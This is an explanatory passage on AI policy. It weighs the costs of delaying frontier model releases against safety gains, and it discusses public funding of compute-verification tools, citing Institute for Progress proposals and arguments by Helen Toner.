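Delay also burdens people who aren't billed for verification, such as customers waiting for a better model. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, warns in a 2026 report that slowing frontier AI development could delay economic growth and new medical treatments. It adds that rules enforced only in the United States may put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones.

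The harm from a delay depends on its length and on how close the developer's rivals are. A 10% slowdown would add about a week to the 67-day reference run. IFP estimates that Chinese and open-weight models trail the frontier by around eight months, so a week would use up about 3% of that lead and a two-week pause about 6%. An approval process that added several months to each model would be a far more serious handicap. The gap between two American companies may be much smaller than eight months, so one of them could lose customers over even a week's delay if its rival did not have to wait.

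The developer's loss is a poor measure of society's loss. When delaying a model by two weeks costs its developer $38 million in sales, some of that money goes to rivals and is not lost to the economy. But some customers also lose out, because the model would have been worth more to them than its price. If the two effects roughly cancel out, a two-week delay is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of a $1 billion accident by at least 3.8 percentage points. A developer that expected to pay for only $100 million of the damage would wait only if the reduction were at least 38 points. Left to itself, it would therefore release some models without delay even when waiting would be better for society.

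Delay helps the public only if someone uses the time well. OpenAI used its two-week pause to strengthen its safeguards, though these did not prevent the September incident. Nobody has published an estimate of the accidents they did prevent, so the benefit of the pause is much harder to estimate than the cost of the idle chips.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing should give a company enough time to meet a safety standard, not impose a fixed delay, according to The Next Web. A developer that is ready early would not have to wait, but the cost would be less predictable, and developers would have an incentive to argue for a lower standard. If companies moved chips from risky research to serving customers, as IFP suggests, people who use existing models would get more computing, while those who need a more capable model would wait longer.

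### The case for public money

Verification tools cost a lot to develop but little to share, so they are good candidates for public funding. If ten developers each spend $5 million on the same kind of system, they spend $50 million in total. If they split the cost of one $5 million system, each pays $500,000, which is 5% of the cost of a $10 million training run instead of 50%. A single company has little reason to pay for a tool that its rivals can then use, and those rivals might not trust a tool it built.

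IFP argues that the technology is too far from commercial use for industry to develop alone. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on it. The cost of equipment is another obstacle. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes perhaps tens of millions. A university laboratory could not easily buy such equipment, let alone take it apart to see whether someone could tamper with it.

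IFP proposes a consortium of government, AI companies and philanthropists to build test clusters, fund research, run prize competitions and eventually build a data centre whose work outsiders can verify. In the most ambitious competition, teams would make mock agreements about how to use their chips, then win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching another team cheating. Public money is especially useful for this kind of testing, because a company selling a verification tool has little reason to pay people to defeat it. The Oxford Martin School concludes that early research can make later agreements cheaper to verify and reduce their security risks.

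Taxpayers would then be subsidising some very rich companies, although a levy on those companies could recover the running costs. A startup would still have to adapt its training code, so small grants for engineering time might help it more than free access to a tool it can't afford to install.
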